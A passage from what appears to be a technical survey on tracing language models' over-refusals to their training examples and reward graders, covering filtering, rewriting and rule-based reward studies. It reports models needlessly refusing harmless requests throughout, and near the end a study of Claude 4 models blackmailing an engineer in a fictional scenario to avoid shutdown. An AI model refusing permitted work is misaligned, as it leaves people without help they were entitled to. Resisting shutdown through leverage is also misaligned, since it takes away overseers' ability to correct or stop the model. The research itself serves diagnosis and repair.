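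EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked individual tokens, but its score was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases when it ranked whole examples. Weckbecker and colleagues think the signal may be concentrated in a few tokens scattered over many examples, so that averaging over an example dilutes it. EK-FAC also worked better when the measured response was only the animal's name rather than a longer answer, which supports measuring refusals by their decisive words.

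Two versions of gradient similarity did worse, and more than a third of their results showed no significant effect. One version subtracted the average score for 16 other animals, much as a measure of over-refusal might subtract refusals of harmful prompts. So subtracting such a baseline in the behavior measure does not by itself make up for a poor estimate of influence.

Ordinary training data may be harder still. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried many standard attribution methods on public training data for the model OLMo 3. Filtering out the examples that the methods selected had little effect on most of the habits they studied, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, but refusal was an exception.

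The methods may have ranked the examples well despite that result. If thousands of examples teach a habit, or if the model had it before the fine-tuning, even a perfect ranking would not identify a small set whose removal would eliminate the habit. To tell whether the ranking was bad or no such set existed, researchers need cases where they already know which examples are responsible, such as a planted backdoor.

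### Several stages of training

The derivation assumes one training set and one minimum, but an assistant's training has several stages, each with its own data and objective. An example from fine-tuning may have taught the model to refuse, and later stages may have strengthened, weakened or redirected what it learned. Calculating the example's influence on the finished model does not account for these later changes.

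Training data attribution can miss the examples a developer is looking for. An example's estimated influence depends on its gradient, which shrinks as the model learns to reproduce the example's response. If later training makes the model refuse a certain kind of request with near certainty, the fine-tuning examples that first taught this refusal will have gradients close to zero, so their estimated influence will also be close to zero.

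Saved versions of the model offer a partial solution. TracIn uses them to measure gradients during training. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a newer method, SOURCE, which combines influence functions with a step-by-step reconstruction of training and gives more accurate estimates when training has several stages. Both methods work only if the developer kept intermediate versions, which outsiders can rarely access.

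Comparing saved versions of a model can show which training stage to search before attribution begins. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* compared versions of OLMo 2 from before and after preference training, and found that the earlier version refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, while the later one complied. The change must have come from preference training, so there was no need to search the fine-tuning data. To trace an overbroad refusal, a developer could run the same harmless prompts through each saved version and note where the refusals begin.

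## What attribution has found about refusals

Refusals seem easier to trace to training examples than most other model behaviors. The evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers ranked training examples by their estimated effect on refusal, changed the top-ranked ones and retrained the model. But most of these experiments traced refusals that developers want to keep, because the requests were harmful.

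### Filtering OLMo 3's training data

In a July 2026 study of OLMo 3, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors by filtering the training data: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing potentially harmful requests.

The researchers started from a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 that had finished mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on math, code and reasoning. To save time, they fine-tuned a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full fine-tuning dataset. They then ranked the examples for each behavior using four kinds of attribution method: EK-FAC, a model judge, an activation-based method, and a probe much like the Vector Filter of Kowal and colleagues. They removed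 the top 10% or 25%, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random examples.

Refusal was the only behavior that filtering clearly reduced, and the probe and the model judge worked best. For most of the behaviors, targeted filtering worked no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern," yet after the top 10% were removed, the model told users that their feelings are valid just as often. Stripping the bold formatting from every training example did not reduce the model's use of bold text.

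The attribution methods succeeded on a problem with a known cause, so they were not simply broken. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Bad examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
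| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation-based method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than the activation-based method, but the model retrained on its selection misbehaved twice as often. The number of bad examples a method finds therefore does not reliably predict how the model will behave after retraining. The model judge did best, but risky financial advice is easy to recognize by reading it, unlike a correct refusal that the model overgeneralizes.

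### Taught and elicited behaviors

Rosser and Lee suspected that fine-tuning had, in what they call the elicited case, brought out most of the seven behaviors rather than taught them. Mid-training had already exposed the model to a lot of assistant-like text, so fine-tuning might only have made it act like an assistant more consistently, with the other habits coming along as part of that role.

To test this idea, they fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone. Most of the behaviors still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, but refusal did not increase. When the researchers added the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, the model refused more often than the one trained on the full dataset minus its top 10%. Removing the selected examples reduced refusals and adding them to unrelated data brought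 refusals back, which together is much better evidence of a cause than either result alone.

Another test cut off a fine-tuned model's response just before a behavior appeared and had the mid-trained model continue it. The mid-trained model behaved similarly for most behaviors. The exceptions were refusing and validating feelings, which suggests that fine-tuning taught them. But filtering worked for only one of the two, so a behavior can be taught and still be hard to remove, which may be because its causes are spread too thinly over the data.

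The distinction matters for over-refusal because a model could learn to refuse from specific examples but overgeneralize for another reason. For instance, the refusals might bring out the nervous character suggested earlier, which would turn down harmless requests too. Deleting a few refusals would then help only if the remaining ones no longer brought out that character.

### What the filtering result leaves open

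The comparison with random removal makes refusal look more traceable than the experiment shows, because the random examples came from the whole dataset rather than from its safety examples, a weakness discussed in the first section. If fewer than 2,500 of the 25,000 examples were refusals, removing the top 10% could have removed all of them. The result therefore shows that attribution can find the refusals in a dataset, but not that some refusals matter more than others.

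Rosser and Lee also measured refusals of potentially harmful requests, not over-refusals. They counted a filter as successful if it made the model less cautious. A developer who used the same filter to correct over-refusal would probably delete safety data, and they didn't test how filtering affected responses to harmless prompts.

The model was also a rough stand-in for a finished assistant. In the researchers' test, about 49% of its responses were usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the official fine-tuned OLMo 3. Full-scale training on 100 times as much data might teach refusals more redundantly, which would make them harder to remove.

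As described earlier, Goodfire found that OLMo 2 began complying with certain harmful requests after preference training. Goodfire's researchers used a probe to find the training examples responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the harmful behavior. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that models with 8 to 70 billion weights lost refusals in a similar way after preference training on public datasets that improved their general performance. So developers can sometimes trace the loss of a refusal, too. But these cases also involve harmful requests, and fixing them makes the model refuse more.

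### Choosing which of 200 examples to drop

Filtering treats refusal as one behavior, while *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* tries to identify which kinds of request each training example makes the model refuse. This is closer to what a developer needs to correct over-refusal, because an example about violence might make the model refuse questions about something else.

The method begins by describing refusals in Llama 3.2 3B with a linear model. For several thousand prompts, the researchers recorded how strongly each of 75 internal features was active, using a sparse autoencoder to extract the features from the tenth layer. They also recorded the log probability that the reply would begin with "I can't." A regression with a ridge penalty, like the one in the toy model, then gave each feature a weight:

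W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X contains the feature activations, Y contains the log probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A positive weight means the feature predicts refusal.

Next, the researchers took one small training step on a single example, measured X and Y again, and estimated how W would change. They repeated this for 200 examples, half of them refusals of supposedly harmful prompts and half helpful answers to harmless ones. An example can change W through how the model represents prompts (X) or how likely it is to refuse them (Y), and the method calculates each effect separately.

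Some training examples had unexpected effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as one would hope, but it also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature that detects requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups. The same example made a feature for copyright questions more predictive of compliance. A refusal to compare penis shapes had its largest effect on a feature for ordinary requests for information. This effect was less than half a standard deviation above average compared with the other training examples, so it was hardly specific to that refusal.

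The training example that most strongly linked the religious and ethnic feature to refusal was a refusal to give reasons why someone cannot speak English. Under most policies this would itself be an over-refusal, because there are plenty of harmless reasons, such as never having had lessons. Like the refusal to list insults, the example comes from the training set that Bianchi and colleagues created.

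The linear model is also too inaccurate to justify much confidence in its weights. The table shows its accuracy at predicting whether Llama would refuse, alongside the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Test prompts | Always guessing the more common outcome | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| Harmful only | 62.6% | 67.3% |
| Harmful only, half of them refused | 50.0% | 63.9% |

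On the mixed prompts, the most relevant set for over-refusal, the linear model was right only 1.6 percentage points more often than the guess. Llama had refused just 1.2% of harmless prompts before fine-tuning, so the regression had few over-refusals to learn from. In most versions, the feature with the largest positive weight was a weak detector of ordinary requests, even though the model refused less often when it was active. The researchers think this positive weight offsets large negative weights elsewhere in the regression. If so, some of the supposedly unintended effects may come from the regression rather than the model.

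As a practical test, the researchers retrained without suspicious examples. In one version, they removed 86 examples whose overall influence went against their labels. In the other, they reviewed the 48 refusals that had moved the linear model most strongly in an unexpected direction. They removed the 34 for which none of the ten most affected features was both relevant to the prompt and pushed in the right direction. They then tested each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

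| Training data | Refusals in training | Helpful answers in training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 100 | 100 | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 removed by score | 53 | 61 | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| 34 removed after review | 66 | 100 | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Leaving out the 34 reviewed examples raised accuracy by 4.5 points over the full set, almost entirely through fewer over-refusals. But it also lowered the share of refusals in the training data, which was 50% in the full set, 46% after removal by score and 40% after review. Accuracy rose in the same order. The study has no random-removal control, so that shift alone might explain the improvement. The result also comes from one training run per dataset, and the improvement amounts to ten harmless prompts.

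The 84.0% accuracy is still slightly below the original model's. On a larger test of 5,000 prompts, which used the probability of "I can't" instead of written replies, the model trained on the reviewed dataset did better than both the one trained on the full dataset and the one without fine-tuning. So removing refusals from the training data can reduce over-refusal while the model keeps refusing harmful requests.

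### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests whether replacing the responses in influential examples is more useful than deleting or reweighting the examples.

For the safety experiment, the researchers used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on OLMo 2 7B's probability of refusing 300 harmful prompts. They selected the 1,600 with the highest influence, the 1,600 with the lowest (those predicted to make refusal less likely), and 1,600 at random. Then they deleted each group, counted it twice, or replaced its responses with stock phrases. Some phrases were refusals on safety grounds, and others were promises to help with no answer, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

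The table shows the average score on five tests of harmful requests, including attempts to trick the model, and the score on XSTest. A higher score on the five tests means a safer model, and the paper treats a fall on XSTest as a sign of over-refusal.

| Change to the responses or weights | Examples changed | Harmful requests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.805 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Highest influence | 0.849 | 0.252 |
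| Rewritten as refusals | Lowest influence | 0.818 | 0.368 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Random | 0.797 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten as agreement | Highest influence | 0.455 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten as agreement | Lowest influence | 0.549 | 0.420 |
| Rewritten as agreement | Random | 0.549 | 0.444 |
| Counted twice | Highest influence | 0.786 | 0.536 |
| Counted twice | Lowest influence | 0.800 | 0.544 |
| Counted twice | Random | 0.799 | 0.524 |
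| Deleted | Highest influence | 0.792 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | Lowest influence | 0.798 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.772 | 0.600 |

Reweighting did not work as the influence scores predicted. Counting the highest-influence examples twice slightly lowered the model's average score, though it should have made the model safer. Deleting them weakened its refusals less than deleting random examples did, when it should have weakened them more. Random deletion also gave the best XSTest score, 0.600. Removing those 1,600 random examples moved the score by more than 8 points, so small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

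Rewriting had much larger effects. Turning the highest-influence examples into stock refusals improved safety but cut the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252. Doing the same to random examples barely changed either score. Both versions added 1,600 refusals from the same set of phrases, so the difference must come from which prompts the refusals were attached to.

This experiment is some of the best evidence against the idea that models learn the same general caution from all refusals. If they did, stock refusals of random requests should have damaged the XSTest score about as much. But random requests are mostly far from anything dangerous, so the experiment can't rule out that any 1,600 safety-related prompts would have had the same effect.

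The lowest-influence examples may also include helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, since these should make refusal less likely. Replacing those answers with refusals would directly teach the model to over-refuse, which could explain the drop to 0.368.

### How the study scored XSTest

Training the model to agree lowered its XSTest score, to 0.252 when the researchers rewrote the highest-influence examples. If a higher score means that the model answers more safe prompts, this training should have raised it.

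The paper's appendix doesn't fully explain how XSTest is scored. It names WildGuard, a safety classifier, as the judge and states that higher is safer for all the main scores, but it gives no formula. Every XSTest score in the table is a multiple of 1/250, and the suite has 250 safe prompts, so the score is probably the share of safe prompts that the model answers.

The replacement responses may explain this, because they agree to help and then stop. A model that has learned to do this may respond to a question about Python processes by enthusiastically promising to help but giving no instructions, and the classifier may not count that as an answer. If so, the two models score 0.252 for different reasons, since one refuses safe questions and the other agrees to answer them but doesn't.

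Another test in the same study makes any interpretation less certain. On harmless prompts from a dataset called WildJailbreak, the score rose from 0.644 to 0.764 when the highest-influence examples became refusals, and fell to 0.288 when they became agreement. A measure of helpfulness should move the other way, so this score apparently increases with refusals. The XSTest results would be much easier to interpret with separate counts of refusals, empty promises and real answers.

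### Finding an example and knowing how to change it

The rewriting experiments show that an influence ranking can be useful even when deleting the top-ranked examples has little effect. But successful rewriting does not show that the original examples caused the behavior. If a developer replaces a recipe with a refusal and the model starts refusing recipes, the new response caused the refusals, regardless of what the model learned from the old one.

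The same study had better results with a related behavior, declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false assumption. After the researchers rewrote the lowest-influence examples, OLMo 2 7B declined 63.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 46.9%, but the share of its refusals that were correct fell from 77% to 68%. Rewriting random examples instead raised the 46.9% only to 50.2%. The gains from targeted rewriting were largest for the kinds of question used in the attribution, so the change was fairly selective.

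Rewriting more examples generally strengthened the effect, which was not true of deletion. Rankings from a model with 1 billion weights also worked better than random selection for training larger models. A developer who plans to rewrite responses could therefore need much less compute for attribution.

The safety experiment may have been less selective because the researchers traced only refusals of harmful prompts. They suggest that their broad set of target prompts caused the over-refusal. An obvious next experiment would be to trace the difference between refusing harmless and harmful prompts, as described in the last section, and then replace mistaken refusals with real answers.

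Attribution is even harder when responses are long. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to find harmful examples they had planted in about 42,000 training conversations. Tracing a model's complete harmful response worked poorly because most of its words were harmless and drowned out the harmful ones. The researchers instead used a classifier to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, checked them by hand, and searched for others with similar gradients.

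One version of the data contained 97 harmful examples and 127 refusals of similarly toxic prompts, so a method based only on topic would have confused the two. Pan and colleagues identified the harmful examples more accurately than existing safety classifiers, and retraining on the filtered data made the models safer.

A developer could adapt this approach by collecting a few clearly mistaken refusals from the training data and searching for other examples that push the weights in the same direction. This should find more mistaken refusals. It would be less likely to find correct refusals that the model overgeneralizes, because a developer can't identify those by checking whether the response was right.

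### The iPhone 13 and the lightning rod

No published study seems to have traced a particular over-refusal to its training examples and then repaired it by changing those examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It traces one over-refusal but doesn't repair it, and it repairs a similar fault that isn't a refusal.

To find faults worth tracing, the researchers used their search tool, SURF. In each round, a language model writes prompts that combine randomly chosen traits, such as a subject and a style. Another model scores the replies for a fault such as needless refusal, and traits from the worst cases are more likely to be chosen in the next round. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary web function named "purchaseVoucher," apparently because the name and an existing function for listing invoices suggested financial fraud.

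SURF found needless refusals in nearly every model tested. It produced 75 prompts for each model, and every one led to a needless refusal in Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 1% in Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search looks for failures, these rates don't describe ordinary use. But in most of the tests, the faults it found usually persisted after rewording, which suggests they were more than flukes.

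Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues did their tracing on Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Using SURF, they found that the model refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. The phone had been on sale for two years by the model's pretraining cutoff, so missing knowledge is an unlikely reason. They then searched the fine-tuning data by keyword and found several examples of responses that refused to give technical details of the phone. They concluded that these examples were meant to teach the model not to reveal confidential information, but had instead taught it to refuse questions about the iPhone 13.

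This fits the pattern expected of a traceable spurious aversion. The trigger is a specific phrase that appears in the suspected examples, and there are only a few of those among roughly 940,000. The match is still a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain Tülu 3 without those examples.

That kind of experiment was run on another fault. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he had not invented it. Its fine-tuning data included about 250 questions with false assumptions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each paired with a correction. The model had apparently learned to reject any question in that form.

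Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these corrections and of properly answered questions about true inventions. Removing corrections and adding true questions each made the models reject true facts less often. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, as the corrections were meant to teach.

Even here, the 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belonged to a dataset of about 11,000 examples that taught the model to push back against users in various ways. Leaving out that dataset made the models reject true facts less often, so a general tendency to contradict had added to the effect of the invention questions. An over-refusal could likewise have both a local cause, such as a few refusals about one phone, and a general one, such as thousands of refusals on other topics.

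The study also compared versions of Tülu 3 from before and after preference training and reinforcement learning. Habits from fine-tuning became stronger in some cases and weaker in others, but in general they did not disappear. This eases the worry that later training would erase the effects of earlier stages and make a finished model's behavior hard to trace to them. But the experiments with invention questions did not include those later stages, so it isn't certain that the repair would survive them.

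The missing experiment on the iPhone 13 would be fairly simple to run, since Tülu 3's data is public and its smallest version has 8 billion weights. Researchers would train one model without the iPhone refusals, a second with real answers in place of those refusals, and a third, as a control, without an equal number of refusals about other subjects. They would then ask each model about the iPhone 13, other phones and information that really is confidential. If only the first two models answer the iPhone questions, and all three still protect confidential information, the researchers will have traced the over-refusal to the iPhone examples and corrected it.

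## Refusals learned from rewards

Murray and colleagues could use a keyword search to look for the source of Tülu 3's iPhone 13 refusals, because someone had put the refusals into its fine-tuning data. With reinforcement learning, there may be no such examples to search for. If a model learned to refuse a harmless question from a grader's scores, the cause may be a rule in the grader, and the only refusals involved may be ones the model wrote during training. Ranking stored examples by influence would miss that cause, so the developer has to find out which responses the grader scores highly, and why.

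### How a grader can make refusing pay

Suppose a grader scores each response from 0 to 10 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is 80% of the safety score plus 20% of the helpfulness score. The table shows invented scores for three responses to the question about killing a Python process.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless answer | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
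| Answer with no warning about losing unsaved data | 7 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Refusal | 10 | 1 | 8.2 |

The refusal gets full marks for safety because it contains nothing that could cause harm. A flawless answer would score 10, but the model can't always produce one. If a share x of its answers are flawless and the rest lack the warning, answering earns 7.2 + 2.8x on average, which exceeds the refusal's 8.2 only when x is above about 36%. Training with this grader would therefore teach a model to answer easy questions and refuse hard ones, even though nobody wrote a rule against answering the hard ones.

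A small difference in reward can have a large effect. The algorithm usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets how strongly it penalizes drift. At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β), so training multiplies the odds of refusing by

e^((reward for refusing − reward for answering)/β)

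Suppose β is 0.25 and every answer lacks the warning, so that refusing earns 1 point more than answering. A model that initially refuses 4% of the time has refusal odds of 1 to 24. Training multiplies those odds by e⁴, or about 55, so the model ends up refusing about 69% of the time. If refusing earned only half a point more, the final rate would be about 24%.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a general habit traced to a narrow reward is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The case shows how a developer can trace a learned behavior, but it doesn't show why models refuse, because the habit was verbal and not a refusal.

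After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. That didn't seem alarming, but after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. "Nerdy," one of the personalities users could choose, produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin." It used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

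The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by the words should do so in about half, so this is good evidence if there were many datasets, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the score differences.

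OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Developers also reuse model outputs as data for supervised fine-tuning, which can reinforce a habit. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

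OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. The increase fits the explanation that reused outputs sustained the behavior. But OpenAI doesn't report training two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, which would settle the cause.

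If refusals spread in the same way, training on one topic may cause refusals on another. For example, a grader used only for conversations about self-harm could make a model more likely to refuse programming questions, and a developer who searched the programming tasks for the cause would find nothing wrong.

### Auditing a reward for refusals

A developer could adapt OpenAI's method by first collecting harmless prompts that the model refuses and grouping them by subject, system prompt, language and available tools. If one group accounts for a much larger share of refusals than of traffic, as the Nerdy personality did for mentions of goblins, the search for a cause could start there. An even spread would suggest a general cause, such as a grader that takes off too many points for small flaws.

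The next step is to compare saved checkpoints, as described earlier. If the refusals were already common after supervised fine-tuning, the reward may only have strengthened them. If they first appeared during reinforcement learning, soon after the developer added a new grader or training environment, that addition is a likely cause.

The most informative step compares refusals and answers to the same prompt. The developer samples perhaps 50 responses to each prompt, separates the refusals from the answers, and calculates for each grader:

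gap = average score of the refusals − average score of the answers

In the invented example, an answer without the warning has a gap of 10 − 7 = +3 on safety and 1 − 8 = −7 on helpfulness. After weighting, these gaps contribute +2.4 and −1.4, for a total of +1.0 in favor of refusing. The preference for refusing therefore comes from the safety grader's scores, and the developer can investigate why omitting the warning lowers the safety score by three points. Harmful prompts need the same calculation because the gap should be positive for them.

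This is harder to do with refusals than with goblins. A response that mentions a goblin can be nearly identical to one that doesn't, but a refusal differs from an answer in length, tone and almost everything else, so the score gap alone doesn't show which difference affected the grader's score. It would help to change one thing at a time, such as adding the missing warning to an answer, and score the response again. Answers may also get low scores because they are wrong, so someone who knows the policy should check a sample. If the finished model refuses a prompt every time, an earlier checkpoint could supply answers to compare.

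To confirm the cause, the developer would change the reward and retrain from the same checkpoint, with a second run on the old reward as a control. If the refusals persist under the new reward, the model may be learning them from reused outputs in the fine-tuning data.

### A model that refused everything

OpenAI researchers had already traced and largely corrected a real case of over-refusal this way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained with a reward model that had learned from human rankings. The chatbot got a perfect score for safety but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set.

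The researchers found that the reward model gave refusals of safe prompts almost the same score as helpful answers. This was because its training data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Raters had ranked several responses to each prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among those responses for raters to mark as bad. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

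To correct this, the researchers took each safe prompt, replaced one of the weaker responses with a refusal from a list of about 50, and retrained. The new chatbot refused about 15% of safe prompts instead of all of them, and human evaluators found no forbidden content in its responses. None of the fine-tuning studies described earlier achieved this, but a model that refuses everything is an easy case. Explaining why a model refuses questions about one phone would be harder, because the cause could be a few rankings among many thousands.

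The chatbot refused every safe prompt even though the reward model scored refusals and answers about equally, possibly because refusing earned a higher reward on harmful prompts and nothing in the reward stopped the habit from spreading to safe ones. Mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt in a similar way. An auditor should therefore treat nearly equal scores for refusals and answers on harmless prompts as a warning sign.

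### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues concluded that instructions can get lost when raters turn them into rankings and a reward model then has to infer them. Their main proposal, rule-based rewards, applies the instructions directly during reinforcement learning. The policy sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should briefly refuse and those, such as requests about self-harm, that it should decline with more care. The researchers break the desired behavior down into simple propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental." A language model estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

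R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

R_helpful is the score from a reward model that learned only from ratings of helpfulness. To set the weights w, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each prompt. For a harmful prompt, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimizes

max(0, 1 + R(worse response) − R(better response))

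The loss reaches zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Fitting the roughly 20 weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, and the researchers had to label only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. If the chatbot refuses a safe prompt during training, it loses points immediately, even if no rater has ranked such a refusal.

The table compares chatbots trained with three kinds of reward. Human evaluators counted the refusals, and an automated grader checked the responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

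| Reward | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human safety rankings, after the repair | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The rules eliminated most of the over-refusals that came with the human rankings, but they also let more unsafe responses through. Adding the rules to the reward model based on human rankings had the same effects. In a smaller chatbot, over-refusals fell from about 25% to 8%, and unsafe responses rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. A developer could correct an overcautious reward this way without collecting new rankings, but would have to accept more unsafe responses.

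Chatbots also over-refused more when trained with smaller graders, but they were about equally safe. The largest grader classified the propositions correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. Mu and colleagues think that small graders mainly encourage refusals. If so, a better grader could reduce over-refusal even if the rules stay the same.

### Safe-completion training

Rule-based rewards still depend on sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which scores what the response contains instead of whether the model was right to refuse. Fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that stays within safe limits, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the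 reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each from 0 to 1. A serious violation of the policy has an s of 0 and so earns nothing, however helpful it is. A borderline response loses only part of its reward. A response can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something useful instead.

Multiplying the scores reverses the result in the invented example. The answer without the warning now scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the refusal scores 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10. But the formula can't make up for a bad safety grader. If the grader gave the answer only 0.1 for safety, the answer would score 0.08 and lose to the refusal. Giving credit for indirect help creates another risk. A polite refusal with good suggestions might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, and the product, 0.60, also beats 0.56. A model could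 learn from this to offer alternatives to people who needed an answer.

In a similar example from the paper, a user asks what current, battery and wiring will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away. OpenAI's older o3, which had learned to either comply or refuse, gave full specifications. When the researchers reworded the question to begin "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance," o3 refused, although the information requested was the same. GPT-5 declined to give specifications even for the original wording, and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. Yuan and colleagues present this as an improvement, and under OpenAI's policy it probably is, but o3's answer to the original wording would have been more helpful to a licensed fireworks technician.

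To test the method, the researchers trained two models resembling o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. An automated grader marked each response as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

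| Prompts | Safety, matched models | Helpfulness, matched models | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | Up 9 points |
| Harmful | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | Up 10 points |

Helpfulness scores on harmless prompts matter most for over-refusal, and they changed the least. The large gain on harmful prompts mostly means that justified refusals became more useful, since a bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and a refusal with safety advice or good alternatives scores 2 or 3. Some of the gain may come from fewer over-refusals, because the classifier that sorted the prompts tended to label ambiguous ones as harmful. Refusal rates on the harmless prompts would have been more informative than average helpfulness.

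The new method also did better in other tests. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless lookalikes, the matched models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Human reviewers who compared the matched models on prompts about illicit behavior found the new model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the old one's 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. In automated tests, however, the new model gave unsafe responses slightly more often to harmful requests about illicit behavior, though Yuan and colleagues expect these extra failures to be mostly minor.

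OpenAI also loosened its policy on illicit behavior. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse anything too close to advice for wrongdoing. Under the new one, it can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, as long as it doesn't meaningfully help anyone steal a car. Refusing to give that overview used to be correct but now counts as an over-refusal, so some of GPT-5's improvement may come from the policy rather than the reward. GPT-5's results on Health-ORSC-Bench show that over-refusal remained common in some areas.

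### Teaching reasons

Changing a reward won't help if the reward isn't the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, whether the behavior had spread from other training, or whether safety training had left a gap. They settled mainly on the gap. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the model in the scenario was using tools. Misbehavior also decreased during reinforcement learning, which would be strange if the rewards were causing it.

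Fine-tuning a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation reduced the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset worked equally well, even though the assistant in it faces no temptation and only advises users who do. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to better fit its constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

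Varying the training environments also helped. The researchers added tools and more elaborate system prompts to chats in which users made harmful requests. Although the model never needed the tools, its behavior in the test scenarios improved faster than with the plain chats alone. If over-refusal works the same way, a developer who wants a model to answer harmless questions while using tools should include tools in some of the training, rather than rely on good behavior in chats to carry over.

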